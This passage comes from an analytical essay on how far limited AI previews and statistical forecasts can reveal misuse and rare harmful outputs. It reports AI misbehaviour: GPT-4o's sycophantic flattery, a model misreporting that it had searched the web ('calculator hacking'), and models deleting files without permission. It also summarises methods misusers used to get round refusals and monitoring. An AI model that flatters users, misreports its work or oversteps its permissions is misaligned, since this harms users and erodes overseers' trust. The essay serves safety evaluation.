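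p = q × r + (1 − q) × 0 = q × r

Vetting lowers the share of would-be misusers in the preview. Let k be a would-be misuser's chance of admission divided by anyone else's. As long as would-be misusers are rare, the rate in the preview is very close to:

rate in the preview = k × q × r

Sampling bias depends on the ratio k. If a preview has few places and turns away 99% of applicants at random, k is still 1 and the sample isn't biased.

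Suppose that one person in a million is a would-be misuser and that each of them would act during the preview, so that r is 1. Suppose also that vetting removes 99 in 100 of them and admits everyone else. The rate in the preview falls to 1 in 100 million, and the developer needs about 300 million users for a 95% chance of including at least one case. That is a quarter of ChatGPT's weekly users, too many for a limited preview.

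| Share of would-be misusers removed | Rate in the preview | Users needed for a 95% chance of one case | Chance of a case among 3,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 0.3% |
| 90% | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 0.03% |
| 99% | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 0.0003% |
| All | 0 | no number is enough | 0 |

The limit of 1 in 1,000 that the rule of three gives for 3,000 clean users therefore applies only to the population from which the developer drew the preview's users. To get a limit for the public, the developer has to divide by k. The public limit is 1 in 10 if vetting removes 99% of would-be misusers. At 99.9%, it rises to 100%, so the preview does not rule out any rate of misuse among the public.

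The developer also doesn't know k. To estimate it, the developer would have to know how many would-be misusers it rejected and how many it admitted. If a preview has no incidents, the vetting may have worked well, or no would-be misusers may have applied.

Finding no misuse under restricted access can reveal little about demand outside it, as attempts to distil Anthropic's models illustrate. Anthropic found no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which was open to the general public. But since February 2026 it had disrupted distillation campaigns by seven Chinese AI labs against its generally available models. One campaign, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July. Anyone who looked only at the restricted models might have concluded that distillation was rare. The comparison is imperfect because distillation isn't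 severe misuse in the sense used here, and the restricted models had their own safeguards.

Vetting is never perfect, so k is unlikely to be exactly zero. An attacker who broke into companies and extorted them also claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) from two of them. That record might have looked good on an application for a cybersecurity preview. The scientists in Anthropic's biology cases were working researchers, some backed by credible institutions. A developer that checked qualifications could well have admitted them.

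Vetting helps a preview less than it might seem to, because the misusers who pass are likely to be those who look most like legitimate users, which would also make them the hardest to recognise in the logs. For example, vetting might exclude careless fraudsters but admit careful ones, leaving the developer with fewer cases to find, each harder to notice.

### Waiting, adapting and buying access

Would-be misusers who do get into a preview may also behave differently there than they would after launch, which would lower r. One reason is that serious schemes take time. The Russian drone group created its accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 but began the weapons work only in mid-May. In a preview that ended in April, the group would have looked like ordinary users. The dating-app studio had to build its apps, get them past Apple's and Google's reviewers and recruit workers before it could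 defraud people at scale.

If would-be misusers' preparation times are spread evenly between zero and twelve months, only a twelfth of them will have started misusing the system by the end of a one-month preview. If one user in a million is a would-be misuser, the number of users needed for a 95% chance of at least one case during the preview is then 36 million, compared with 3 million if no preparation were needed. This is true even if users are not vetted.

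Misusers can also wait because they have alternatives. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an influence operation against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but OpenAI found that the user's later status reports suggested the operation had gone ahead without it. A researcher working on bird flu used some of Anthropic's weakest models because the classifiers on stronger ones blocked that kind of work. Someone who can already get most of what they need from an existing model has little reason to apply for a preview and give their name.

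Attackers who keep trying adapt their methods. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using new subscriptions under new identities. The platform also used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Claude refused nine out of ten of another group's openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the group later spread the same work over smaller sessions.

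Some attackers test their techniques before using them at scale. One AI lab sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract its hidden reasoning. Most failed, but the lab used the ones that worked in a much larger campaign. A preview might capture the tests but miss the campaign, and its data would then make the safeguards look stronger than they were.

People who know they are being watched may behave better than usual, or at least hide more. The dating apps contained a component that was active only while an app store was reviewing them. The virology platform sent its users' requests through a service that retained no data. Preview users usually know that the developer is interested in what they do, so someone planning misuse has good reason to make only harmless requests until the system has millions of users. Honest participants may also avoid legitimate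 but sensitive questions, which would give the developer less practice at distinguishing those questions from misuse.

A misuser can still get into a preview despite the vetting by buying or stealing access. The proxy services that Anthropic describes create thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards, and also use access keys stolen from real companies. But a preview with 3,000 known participants has few accounts to steal, and an invented identity is less likely to pass its vetting. Stealing accounts and using false identities both become much easier after general release, so most of this misuse occurs then.

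### Would random admission help?

Instead of vetting participants, a developer could open a waiting list to the public and choose from it by lottery. This would address part of the selection argument, because every applicant would have the same chance of admission and k would be 1 among applicants. For a misuse that one applicant in a million would commit during the preview, the required sample would fall from 300 million users to 3 million.

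That is still a thousand times more than a preview of 3,000 people. A lottery removes the bias from the developer choosing participants, but it doesn't make the sample larger. It also doesn't change how long a fraud takes to prepare or whether anyone recognises it.

The people on a waiting list may also differ from the public. Misusers who are happy with an older model might never apply, so the sample would include too few of them. An organised group might instead fill the list with false accounts. If a group with 15,000 accounts joined a list of 1.5 million, a lottery for 3,000 places would give it about 30 on average. The preview would then be quite likely to include large networks, but still unlikely to include any particular misuser acting alone. The developer could reduce the flooding by checking identities, but this would bring back some of the selection the lottery was meant to remove.

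A lottery also has a drawback, because the developer gives up control over who is exposed to the system and who can exploit it. When misuse is rare, this risk is small on average, since a random group of 3,000 would almost certainly contain no would-be misusers. The developer would learn little from the preview for the same reason. If one successful misuse could be catastrophic, a developer may not accept even a small risk. Anthropic concluded from its biology cases that programmes for trusted users are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. A developer can hire testers to imitate the people it excludes, but they can't reveal how many such people there are.

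## Which failures does a small preview find?

Most faults in an AI system can occur without a malicious user. A chatbot that invents references will do so for anyone who asks for references, so trusted users run into the problem about as often as the public would. A preview of 3,000 people is large for finding faults like this.

If a failure affects 1 user in 500 during the preview, the expected number of affected users is six, and the detection formula gives only a 0.25% chance that no user is affected.

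| Preview users | Expected number affected | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 86% |
| 1,500 | 3 | 95% |
| 3,000 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 6,000 | 12 | over 99.99% |

The first 1,500 users bring the chance of finding the failure to 95%. The next 1,500 add less than five percentage points, and a further 3,000 add about a quarter of a point. More users would also give a better estimate of how common the failure is, but halving the error takes four times as many. The developer can usually start fixing a bug without knowing its exact rate.

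Someone also has to notice the failure. If only 1 affected user in 10 complains or appears in the developer's flags, the chance of learning about the failure from 3,000 users drops to 45%. Doubling the number of users would raise it to 70%. If interviews got half of the affected users among the original 3,000 to mention the problem, the chance would be 95%. This is a good reason to keep a preview small enough for staff to interview the participants.

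### What a fault costs before and after launch

Finding a failure early mainly reduces the number of people it reaches. A failure that affects 1 user in 500 would reach six people in the preview. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, and the same failure would reach a million of them.

The release of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, shows what fixing problems late involves. OpenAI released it widely in July 2026, after the limited preview with selected partners, and launched a redesigned desktop app around the same time. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch* reports that users then complained that they were exhausting their usage limits and couldn't find their chats and projects. Some workflows that used several AI agents had become worse, and plugin submission had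 bugs. OpenAI's team spent 24 hours reading feedback, reset the usage limits twice in one day and promised a larger update for the following week.

A few thousand people trying the finished app would probably have found most of these problems. The June preview gave partners access to the model, but they may not have tried the new app. A preview is only good at finding common failures in the product its participants use.

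Some faults do damage that no later update can undo. Several users reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files without permission, and one developer said he had lost a production database, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol users report missing files, deleted databases* (2026). Nobody knows how often this happened, and the newspaper cautioned that there was no statistically reliable evidence that the model was at fault. OpenAI had already documented a comparable case in the system card, the safety report released with the model. A user had authorised the deletion of three named virtual machines, and the model couldn't find any with those names. OpenAI therefore knew this kind of failure was possible, and a preview could have given it a rough estimate of the rate if the failure was common enough to occur a few times among the participants.

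### Estimating what the preview has missed

Once a developer has a list of failures from a preview, it may want to know how many of the failures after launch will be of a kind that isn't on the list. The Good–Turing estimate answers this. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed it while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War:

chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of failures seen

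Suppose preview users send in 200 failure reports, staff sort them into kinds, and 12 kinds appear only once. The estimated chance that the next report describes a new kind of failure is then 12/200, or 6%.

This works because comparing report 201 with the first 200 is almost the same as comparing one of those 200 with the other 199. Twelve of the 200 reports are the only one of their kind, so 6% have no match among the other 199. The chance that report 201 will be of a new kind should therefore also be about 6%.

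The algebra is short. Let p_i be the share of all failures that belong to kind i. For the next failure to be a new one of kind i, that kind must be absent from n reports and then occur. Adding up over all kinds gives:

expected chance of a new kind = Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^n

expected value of the estimate = Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1)

The two sums differ by a single factor of (1 − p_i) in each term, so on average the estimate is slightly too high, by at most 1/n. For 200 reports, that is at most half a percentage point.

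A single estimate can be much further off. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a paper about false answers from chatbots, cites a guarantee that the error is, with 95% probability, at most:

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / n)

For 200 reports the error bound is 36 percentage points, so the true chance could be as high as 42%. A developer would need about 7,200 reports to guarantee an error of no more than six points. The error is usually smaller than the bound, because the bound has to hold for every possible mix of failures, but the 6% estimate is still rough.

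Even a small percentage can mean many failures at full scale. If the 200 reports came from 60,000 conversations, the chance that the next conversation contains a new kind of failure is 12 in 60,000, or 1 in 5,000. If 1.2 billion people then held 20 conversations each in a month, about 4.8 million of them would contain a kind of failure the preview had missed. This assumes that the public uses the system the way the preview's participants did.

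Software testers faced this problem before AI developers did. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares testing a program to surveying insects in a rainforest, where ecologists use the species they have seen only once or twice to estimate how many they have missed. Böhme tested the idea on fuzzing, which automatically runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find bugs. Over a combined 8.2 months of fuzzing six open-source programs, the estimates had fairly low bias and improved with more inputs. This was encouraging because the fuzzer generated new inputs based on what it had already found, which breaks the assumption of random sampling.

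The estimate still depends on who is searching. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), the estimate in security testing gives the chance that an attacker finds something the tester missed, but only if the attacker has similar or fewer resources and a tool that is no more efficient. Likewise, an estimate from trusted users applies only to people who use the system as they do, which excludes a determined fraudster.

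### When to stop looking

The estimate fluctuates, so a developer who recalculates it every evening and ends the preview once it falls below some target will tend to stop on a day when it happens to be too low. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, designed a method to prevent this. It produces an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure, and with 95% probability the limit holds at every point in the test, so the developer can check it as often as needed.

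The researchers tried the method on records of real programmers working with AI coding agents. An AI judge identified the failures, and the researchers sorted them into 538 kinds. They then simulated a test by drawing sessions at random. At the start, about 15% of sessions would have shown a new kind of failure, and this share fell slowly. With a target of 10%, the test could stop only after 3,045 sessions on average.

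A preview with 3,000 active users would reach that number of sessions quickly, but the target is weak because up to 1 session in 10 could still reveal something new. The result also depends on how finely the researchers divided the failures. They started from 1,033 sessions that seemed to have gone badly, an average of fewer than two per kind. With broader categories, most kinds would have turned up sooner and the test would have ended earlier.

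A developer therefore has to choose categories that match its purpose. Li and colleagues suggest counting a failure as new if the existing fixes wouldn't prevent it, which is more useful than counting every differently worded mistake. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts Good–Turing differently by also counting situations that appear in the data, but too rarely for anyone to rely on the system in them. This makes sense for a preview too, because one report is often not enough to understand a failure.

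Li and colleagues also show how to correct for differences between preview users' requests and the public's. If programming makes up 40% of requests in the preview but only 10% after launch, each programming failure counts as a quarter of a failure. The developer has to know the ratio of the two shares for each kind of request, and the ratios must have an upper limit. The correction can't help with a group that vetting excludes entirely, because there are no observations of that group to reweight.

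The most important limitation for severe misuse is that Good–Turing measures only the frequency of failures, not their severity. The estimate would be 6% whether the 12 kinds seen once were all layout glitches or included a working recipe for a nerve agent. A catastrophic kind that accounts for one failure in 10 million could cause most of the harm while adding almost nothing to the 6%. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own method and add that if a single failure can do unlimited harm, no method based on sampling can put an upper limit on the expected harm from unseen failures.

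### The DALL·E 2 preview

OpenAI's preview of DALL·E 2 is a good historical example because the company published some numbers. It began in April 2022 with 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, according to OpenAI (2022). By 18 May, users had made over 3 million images, as Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, reported. The shares already mentioned, under 0.05% of downloaded or publicly shared images flagged and about 30% of those flags confirmed, imply a ceiling on confirmed violations:

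0.0005 × 0.30 = 0.00015, or about 1 in 6,700

The denominator is the number of images that people downloaded or shared, which OpenAI didn't publish. If people had downloaded or shared all 3 million images, there would have been at most about 450 confirmed violations, and if they had downloaded or shared a tenth of them, at most 45. It's also unclear how many users were responsible, so the figures don't give a rate per user.

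The ceiling covers only violations that the automated checks flagged and a reviewer confirmed, so the true rate could be higher if the checks missed many. Jang also gave a single total for all violations, so a mildly sexual picture counts the same as a forged image made to defraud someone.

By September, people were making over 2 million images a day, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). At May's rate of confirmed violations, there would have been up to 300 violations a day if people had downloaded or shared every image, and up to 30 if they had downloaded or shared a tenth. In November, OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022) reported over 4 million images a day, which would double both figures.

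Neither projection is a forecast, because OpenAI had opened access from vetted artists to anyone who signed up, which probably raised the rate of violations, and had improved its filters, which probably lowered it. The projection is still useful for planning. At 2 million images a day, a flag rate of 0.05% would mean up to 1,000 flags a day for staff to review, so the company could estimate roughly how many reviewers it would need. It couldn't have done this without some real use.

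The preview also found a very common failure. Someone who asked for a picture of a firefighter, without mentioning race or gender, often got an image that reflected biases in the training data. Early users reported biased and sensitive images, and OpenAI used these reports to develop and evaluate a fix that it introduced in July 2022. In the company's internal evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the fix. OpenAI didn't give the starting level, so it's hard to know how well the fix solved the problem. Still, the preview worked as its supporters would expect, because ordinary requests revealed a widespread fault and OpenAI had begun to correct it before DALL·E reached 1.5 million users.

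OpenAI widened access gradually, which gave it time to make these repairs. From May it admitted up to 1,000 people a week from the waiting list, and the paid beta that began in July brought in over a million people. During the preview it also made its filters more accurate and blocked uploads of realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures. Those two blocks addressed a risk of deception that OpenAI could foresee before any case appeared, so they are weaker evidence of what the preview revealed.

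### What OpenAI learned from GPT-3

OpenAI's 2022 account of GPT-3 is often the starting point for the claim that real use reveals misuse that nobody expected. Before the release, the company worried mostly about influence operations. It built its guidelines and detection systems around misleading political content and, for its programming model Codex, malware. In practice it found a much wider range of misuse, including the medical spam and racist role-play described earlier. It hadn't anticipated some kinds at all and had underestimated how common others would be.

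OpenAI didn't say which of these cases dated from the private beta. People mostly send spam at scale, so much of it may well have appeared only once access was easy to get.

OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's answers because people running past influence operations had written long misleading texts by hand. In a pilot, it then let a small number of customers generate longer texts and found that the limits had little effect on policy violations. The company came to believe that short content amplifying misleading posts could be the greater risk. It published neither the number of customers nor the number of violations, so outsiders can't tell how precise the result was.

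The pilot worked because OpenAI already had a specific question about a safeguard and could compare violations with and without it. The result also spared honest customers a restriction that had little effect. Finding unexpected kinds of misuse required wider use, because the company had to wait for people with unusual aims to appear. But even for testing safeguards, a pilot with selected customers has a weakness. If none of them was trying to run an influence operation, the pilot didn't test the limit's effect on such operations.

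### A common failure that small tests missed

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. The problem was common enough for OpenAI to recognise it within days of release. By the arithmetic at the start of this section, even a small test should have found it, but the small test OpenAI ran before release had positive results.

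OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their reactions with those of users on the old one. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the results seemed to show that people liked the update. Automated evaluations of the model's behaviour also generally looked good, but none of those used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty.

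Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, though sycophancy wasn't explicitly on their list of things to check. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to the impressions of these few specialists, and later called this "the wrong call".

The New York Times, which interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, reported a somewhat sharper disagreement. According to Slashdot's summary of the investigation, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns but was overruled when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. In both accounts, some staff had noticed a problem, but OpenAI gave more weight to user data.

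More test users wouldn't have helped. People often enjoy flattery, so a measure based on approval counted the failure as a success, and a test ten times as large would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The update's training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably made the model more agreeable. The A/B test also looked at such ratings, so it was poorly suited to detecting this effect. Flattery may also do most of its harm over weeks of conversation, and OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

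The update began to reach users on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night to reduce it. On Monday OpenAI began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. That is fast for a software repair, but a very large number of people had already had access to the update for several days.

It's hard to say how much harm those days did. The Decoder relayed the newspaper's finding of nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalised and three who died. The investigation covered more than the April update, and The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) notes that OpenAI's leaders had begun receiving puzzling emails from users in March. These cases are evidence that agreeable models can be dangerous,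 but they don't measure the harm from this one release.

An A/B test isn't a limited preview, since its users aren't vetted and may not know that they are testing anything. A preview in which people describe their experience in their own words might have caught the flattery. OpenAI seems to have thought so too. After the A/B test missed the problem, it promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B results looked good, and it planned another small test, an optional "alpha" phase for users who wanted to give direct feedback.

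### Finding common failures without a preview

A developer with an existing product can also look for common failures by taking conversations people had with an older model, removing identifying details and having the new model write the next reply. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this at OpenAI on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

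A retrospective analysis of GPT-5.1 found that this method would have revealed "calculator hacking" before launch. The model was using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. By GPT-5.4, this happened in about 35 of every 100,000 conversations in the measured data. At that rate, a preview in which 3,000 users each had 20 conversations would contain about 21 cases. But users would have had little reason to report them, because the answer could look normal. An automated audit of the model's records would have been much more likely to find the problem than user complaints.

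Replaying old conversations exposes no one to the new model, so it weakens the case for using previews to find ordinary faults in a chatbot. But it underestimated the rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 by a factor of 21, apparently because the simulated environment differed from the real one. Like a preview, it is also likely to miss rare events. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would be unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million, and the chance is about 10%.

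The case for a preview is strongest when a product lets people do something new. OpenAI had no earlier traffic it could replay to learn what the public would do with DALL·E 2, and old chat logs can't show how people will behave once an AI system can click and type in their browser. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the method works when a model's abilities change this suddenly. A preview with a few thousand real users can at least reveal the common ways the new product goes wrong.

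## Can a small sample forecast rare harmful outputs at full scale?

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get either a refusal or a harmful answer. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that the model gives a particular harmful output when it answers the query once. A test that records one answer per query can hardly distinguish a query that would elicit the output once in 1,000 tries from one that would do so once in a trillion, because both will almost certainly get a refusal. But the first query is far more likely to elicit the output, and a developer can measure its elicitation probability by asking it many times.

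Jones and colleagues use these near misses to forecast a model's behavior over many more queries. If the highest elicitation probabilities grow predictably with sample size, a developer can extrapolate beyond the sample, even if it contains no failures.

The number of harmful outputs after launch depends on how often people attempt misuse and on how often the model complies. These forecasts concern only compliance, so the developer doesn't need any misusers in its preview. It can write the harmful queries itself or have a model write them.

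### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities:

- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful output when the model answers each of the n queries once.

If the queries have elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then:

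aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

These measures can differ greatly for the same model. Suppose 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000. The worst-query risk is 0.001%, and no query is above the 50% threshold, but the aggregate risk is 63%. If one query instead worked 90% of the time and the others never did, the worst-query risk and the aggregate risk would both be 90%. The worst-query risk matters most when attackers can find and reuse a query that works, while the aggregate risk is more suitable when many people each ask once.

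### From near misses to a forecast

The developer first estimates the elicitation probability p of each query in the sample and converts it into a score, using natural logarithms:

score = −log(−log p)

As p rises from 0 to 1, the score rises from minus infinity to plus infinity, so a developer can extend a straight line through the scores as far as it likes without forecasting a probability above 100%.

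The developer then takes the ten highest scores and estimates the survival probability S for each, which is the share of all queries that would score higher. In a sample of 1,000, this is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 1 in 100 for the tenth highest. Ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting a line, gives the constants a and b in:

log S = a × score + b

Higher scores are rarer, so a is negative. Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. Its survival probability is 1/n by definition, and the logarithm of 1/n is −log n, so:

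−log n = a × Q(n) + b

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The forecast for the worst of n queries is then p = e^(−e^(−Q(n))). Jones and colleagues print log n − b where this formula has log n + b, apparently by mistake. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the plus sign.

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent measurements follows one of three families of distribution. In one of them, the Gumbel family, the chance of exceeding x is 1 − e^(−ε), where ε = e^(−(x−μ)/β) and the constants μ and β set the location and spread. When x is large, ε is tiny and 1 − e^(−ε) is almost equal to ε. The logarithm of the chance is then about −(x−μ)/β, a straight line in x.

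The theory doesn't determine which of the three families applies. Jones and colleagues justify their choice partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training. This argument is fairly loose, so the case for the method depends mainly on how accurate its forecasts are.

Suppose that 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001 and that 1 in 1,000 has one of at least 0.001. Between these two points, −log p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, which is a quarter. A straight line in the score means that −log p falls by another quarter with every further tenfold increase in queries:

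| Number of queries | −log p | Worst-query risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1 million | 2.91 | 5.4% |
| 1 billion | 1.23 | 29% |

The formula gives the same answer. With a at about −8.0, b at about −22.4, and the logarithm of a million at 13.8, Q is −1.07 and p is 5.4%. If the sign of b were reversed, the forecast would be 99%.

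The aggregate risk in this example is much higher than 5.4%. If the line holds, the riskiest 1% of queries alone would produce about five harmful answers per million queries, so the chance of at least one in a million queries is over 99%. Yet a test of 1,000 such queries with one answer each would have at least a 90% chance of finding no harmful answers.

The forecast is also sensitive to small errors in the sample. With 1,000 queries, the estimate of 0.001 for the riskiest 1 in 1,000 depends on roughly one query. A true value of 0.0005 would give a forecast of 1.4% for a million queries, while 0.002 would give 15%. For a billion queries, the same two values would give 9% and 56%.

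### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. For each substance, a version of Claude trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries designed to draw out the information. The researchers removed any query that contained a keyword from the answer, since a real attacker wouldn't know it. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their two base models.

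In most experiments, the researchers measured the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence. They could calculate this from the model's word probabilities without generating thousands of answers. For comparison, they used the log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores in each sample.

| Forecast | Typical error, Gumbel method | Typical error, log-normal method |
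|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Behaviour frequency | factor of 6 | factor of 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | factor of 20 | factor of 300 |

The Gumbel method was clearly better than the log-normal method at forecasting worst-query risk, probably because it uses only the riskiest queries. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could persuade a developer to release an unsafe model.

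The paper's introduction gives a more favourable figure, 86% of forecasts within a factor of ten. This covers only one setting, in which the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, whereas the 72% covers many combinations, including samples of only 100. The 86% is also based on at most 76 forecasts. The researchers divided the queries into sets that didn't overlap, and 100,000 queries leave room for only one set of 90,000, so each of the 19 substances could give only one forecast for each of the four models.

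The typical error was a factor of 50, although 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of about 2,500 or more on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so some of these misses may matter little in practice. Still, a developer who makes one forecast can't tell whether it is among the 72%.

Jones and colleagues also ran a more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They generated at least 100 answers to each query and counted an answer as harmful if it contained the relevant keyword anywhere. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of three for assuming that the larger set would contain nothing worse than the sample's worst query. When no query in the sample produced harmful answers more than half the time but one in the larger set did,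 the method predicted this in 75% of cases. The forecasts went no further than 10,000 queries because generating so many answers is expensive.

To apply the method to a preview, a developer would have to run the queries again, because a log normally contains only one answer per query. If 3,000 users held 60,000 conversations, generating 100 answers to one query from each conversation would produce six million answers but add no new users. Jones and colleagues suggest reducing the computation by stopping early on queries that seem unlikely to be among the riskiest.

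### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe model

Angell and colleagues developed a way to measure elicitation probabilities with less computation. To show how much a single answer can miss, they first put 313 harmful requests to five models with publicly available weights, without any jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's refusals). For each request, they took one "greedy" answer, in which the model always picks the most likely next piece of text, and then 10,000 random answers. A separate model judged whether the answers were harmful.

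| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with a harmful answer among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer, not the share of answers that were harmful. The judge's mistakes could inflate this figure. If the judge wrongly flagged just 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, 63% of requests would appear to have produced a harmful one. But the same judge flagged an answer for only 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B, which suggests that its false alarms are rarer than that and don't explain most of the Llama result.

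Generating 10,000 answers to every query is impractical, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, which draws samples from a source where the rare event is common and then corrects the estimate for the oversampling. They sampled from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. To make it, they compared the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, found the direction associated with refusing, and partly removed it.

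The unsafe model gives harmful answers far too often, so each one has to count for less. If the unsafe model is 5,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain answer, that answer counts as 1/5,000 of a case. For k answers, the estimate is:

elicitation probability ≈ (1/k) × sum over harmful answers of (probability under original model ÷ probability under unsafe model)

Suppose that 250 of 500 answers from the unsafe model are harmful and that each has a weight of 1/5,000. The estimated rate of harmful answers from the original model is then 250/5,000 divided by 500, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a developer who sampled 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

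The unsafe model must not differ too much from the original. If it writes harmful answers in a style the original would almost never use, nearly all of them get negligible weights, and the estimate depends on the few that happen to get larger ones. The researchers therefore let the unsafe model write only the opening of some answers before the original took over, or blended the two models' word probabilities. They chose the settings that gave the most stable estimates.

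The results matched those from brute-force sampling, which needed 10 to 20 times as many answers. This check works only for probabilities that brute force can measure, and 10,000 answers will usually contain no case of something that happens once in a million. Angell and colleagues left out queries for which brute force found nothing. Their estimates for much rarer outputs may be right, but this test doesn't confirm them.

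Importance sampling could make Jones and colleagues' forecasts more realistic, because it measures the chance of any harmful answer rather than of one fixed sentence. However, it requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators often lack. It also involves deliberately producing harmful material. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during an evaluation, and an unsafe version of a very capable model would need tight security.

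Angell and colleagues also found that small changes in wording can make a harmful answer much more likely. They had another model write 25 versions of each request with roughly the same meaning. In a subset of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer in 100 tries to 11% of the originals, but to 61% when the researchers used the riskiest version of each. A developer who precisely measures the risk of one phrasing may therefore learn little about the risk of the request in general.

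The researchers then used estimates from 30% of the 7,725 reworded queries to predict the worst-query risk in the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. This was a fairly easy test because the second set was only 2.3 times as large as the first, and versions of the same request would nearly always have appeared in both.

### Where the straight line fails

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecasting method on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They measured the chance that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts of the highest risk were too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen because the error was large, the forecast from a sample of 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for 2,050 others. The second set was only about eight times the size of the sample, so the method can fail badly well below the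 scale of a public launch.

They attribute the errors partly to chance in which queries are sampled. With ten points, this tends to make the forecast slightly too high, which fits the finding that only 34% of the original forecasts were too low. The relationship may also be curved, in which case the forecast is too low if extreme scores are more common than a straight line implies and too high if they are less common.

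The most serious problem for severe misuse is a rare kind of query that the sample doesn't contain. In the earlier example, suppose that 1 query in 10,000 also used a trick that worked 30% of the time. A sample of 1,000 queries would have a 90% chance of missing the trick, and if it did, the forecast for a million queries would still be 5.4%. But those million queries would include about 100 uses of the trick, which would produce about 30 harmful answers. Fitting the line more carefully wouldn't help, because the other queries contain no information about the trick.

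Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, a game in which a model had to keep a password secret and a simulated grid with traps. These results don't show that a developer could forecast weapons assistance this way.

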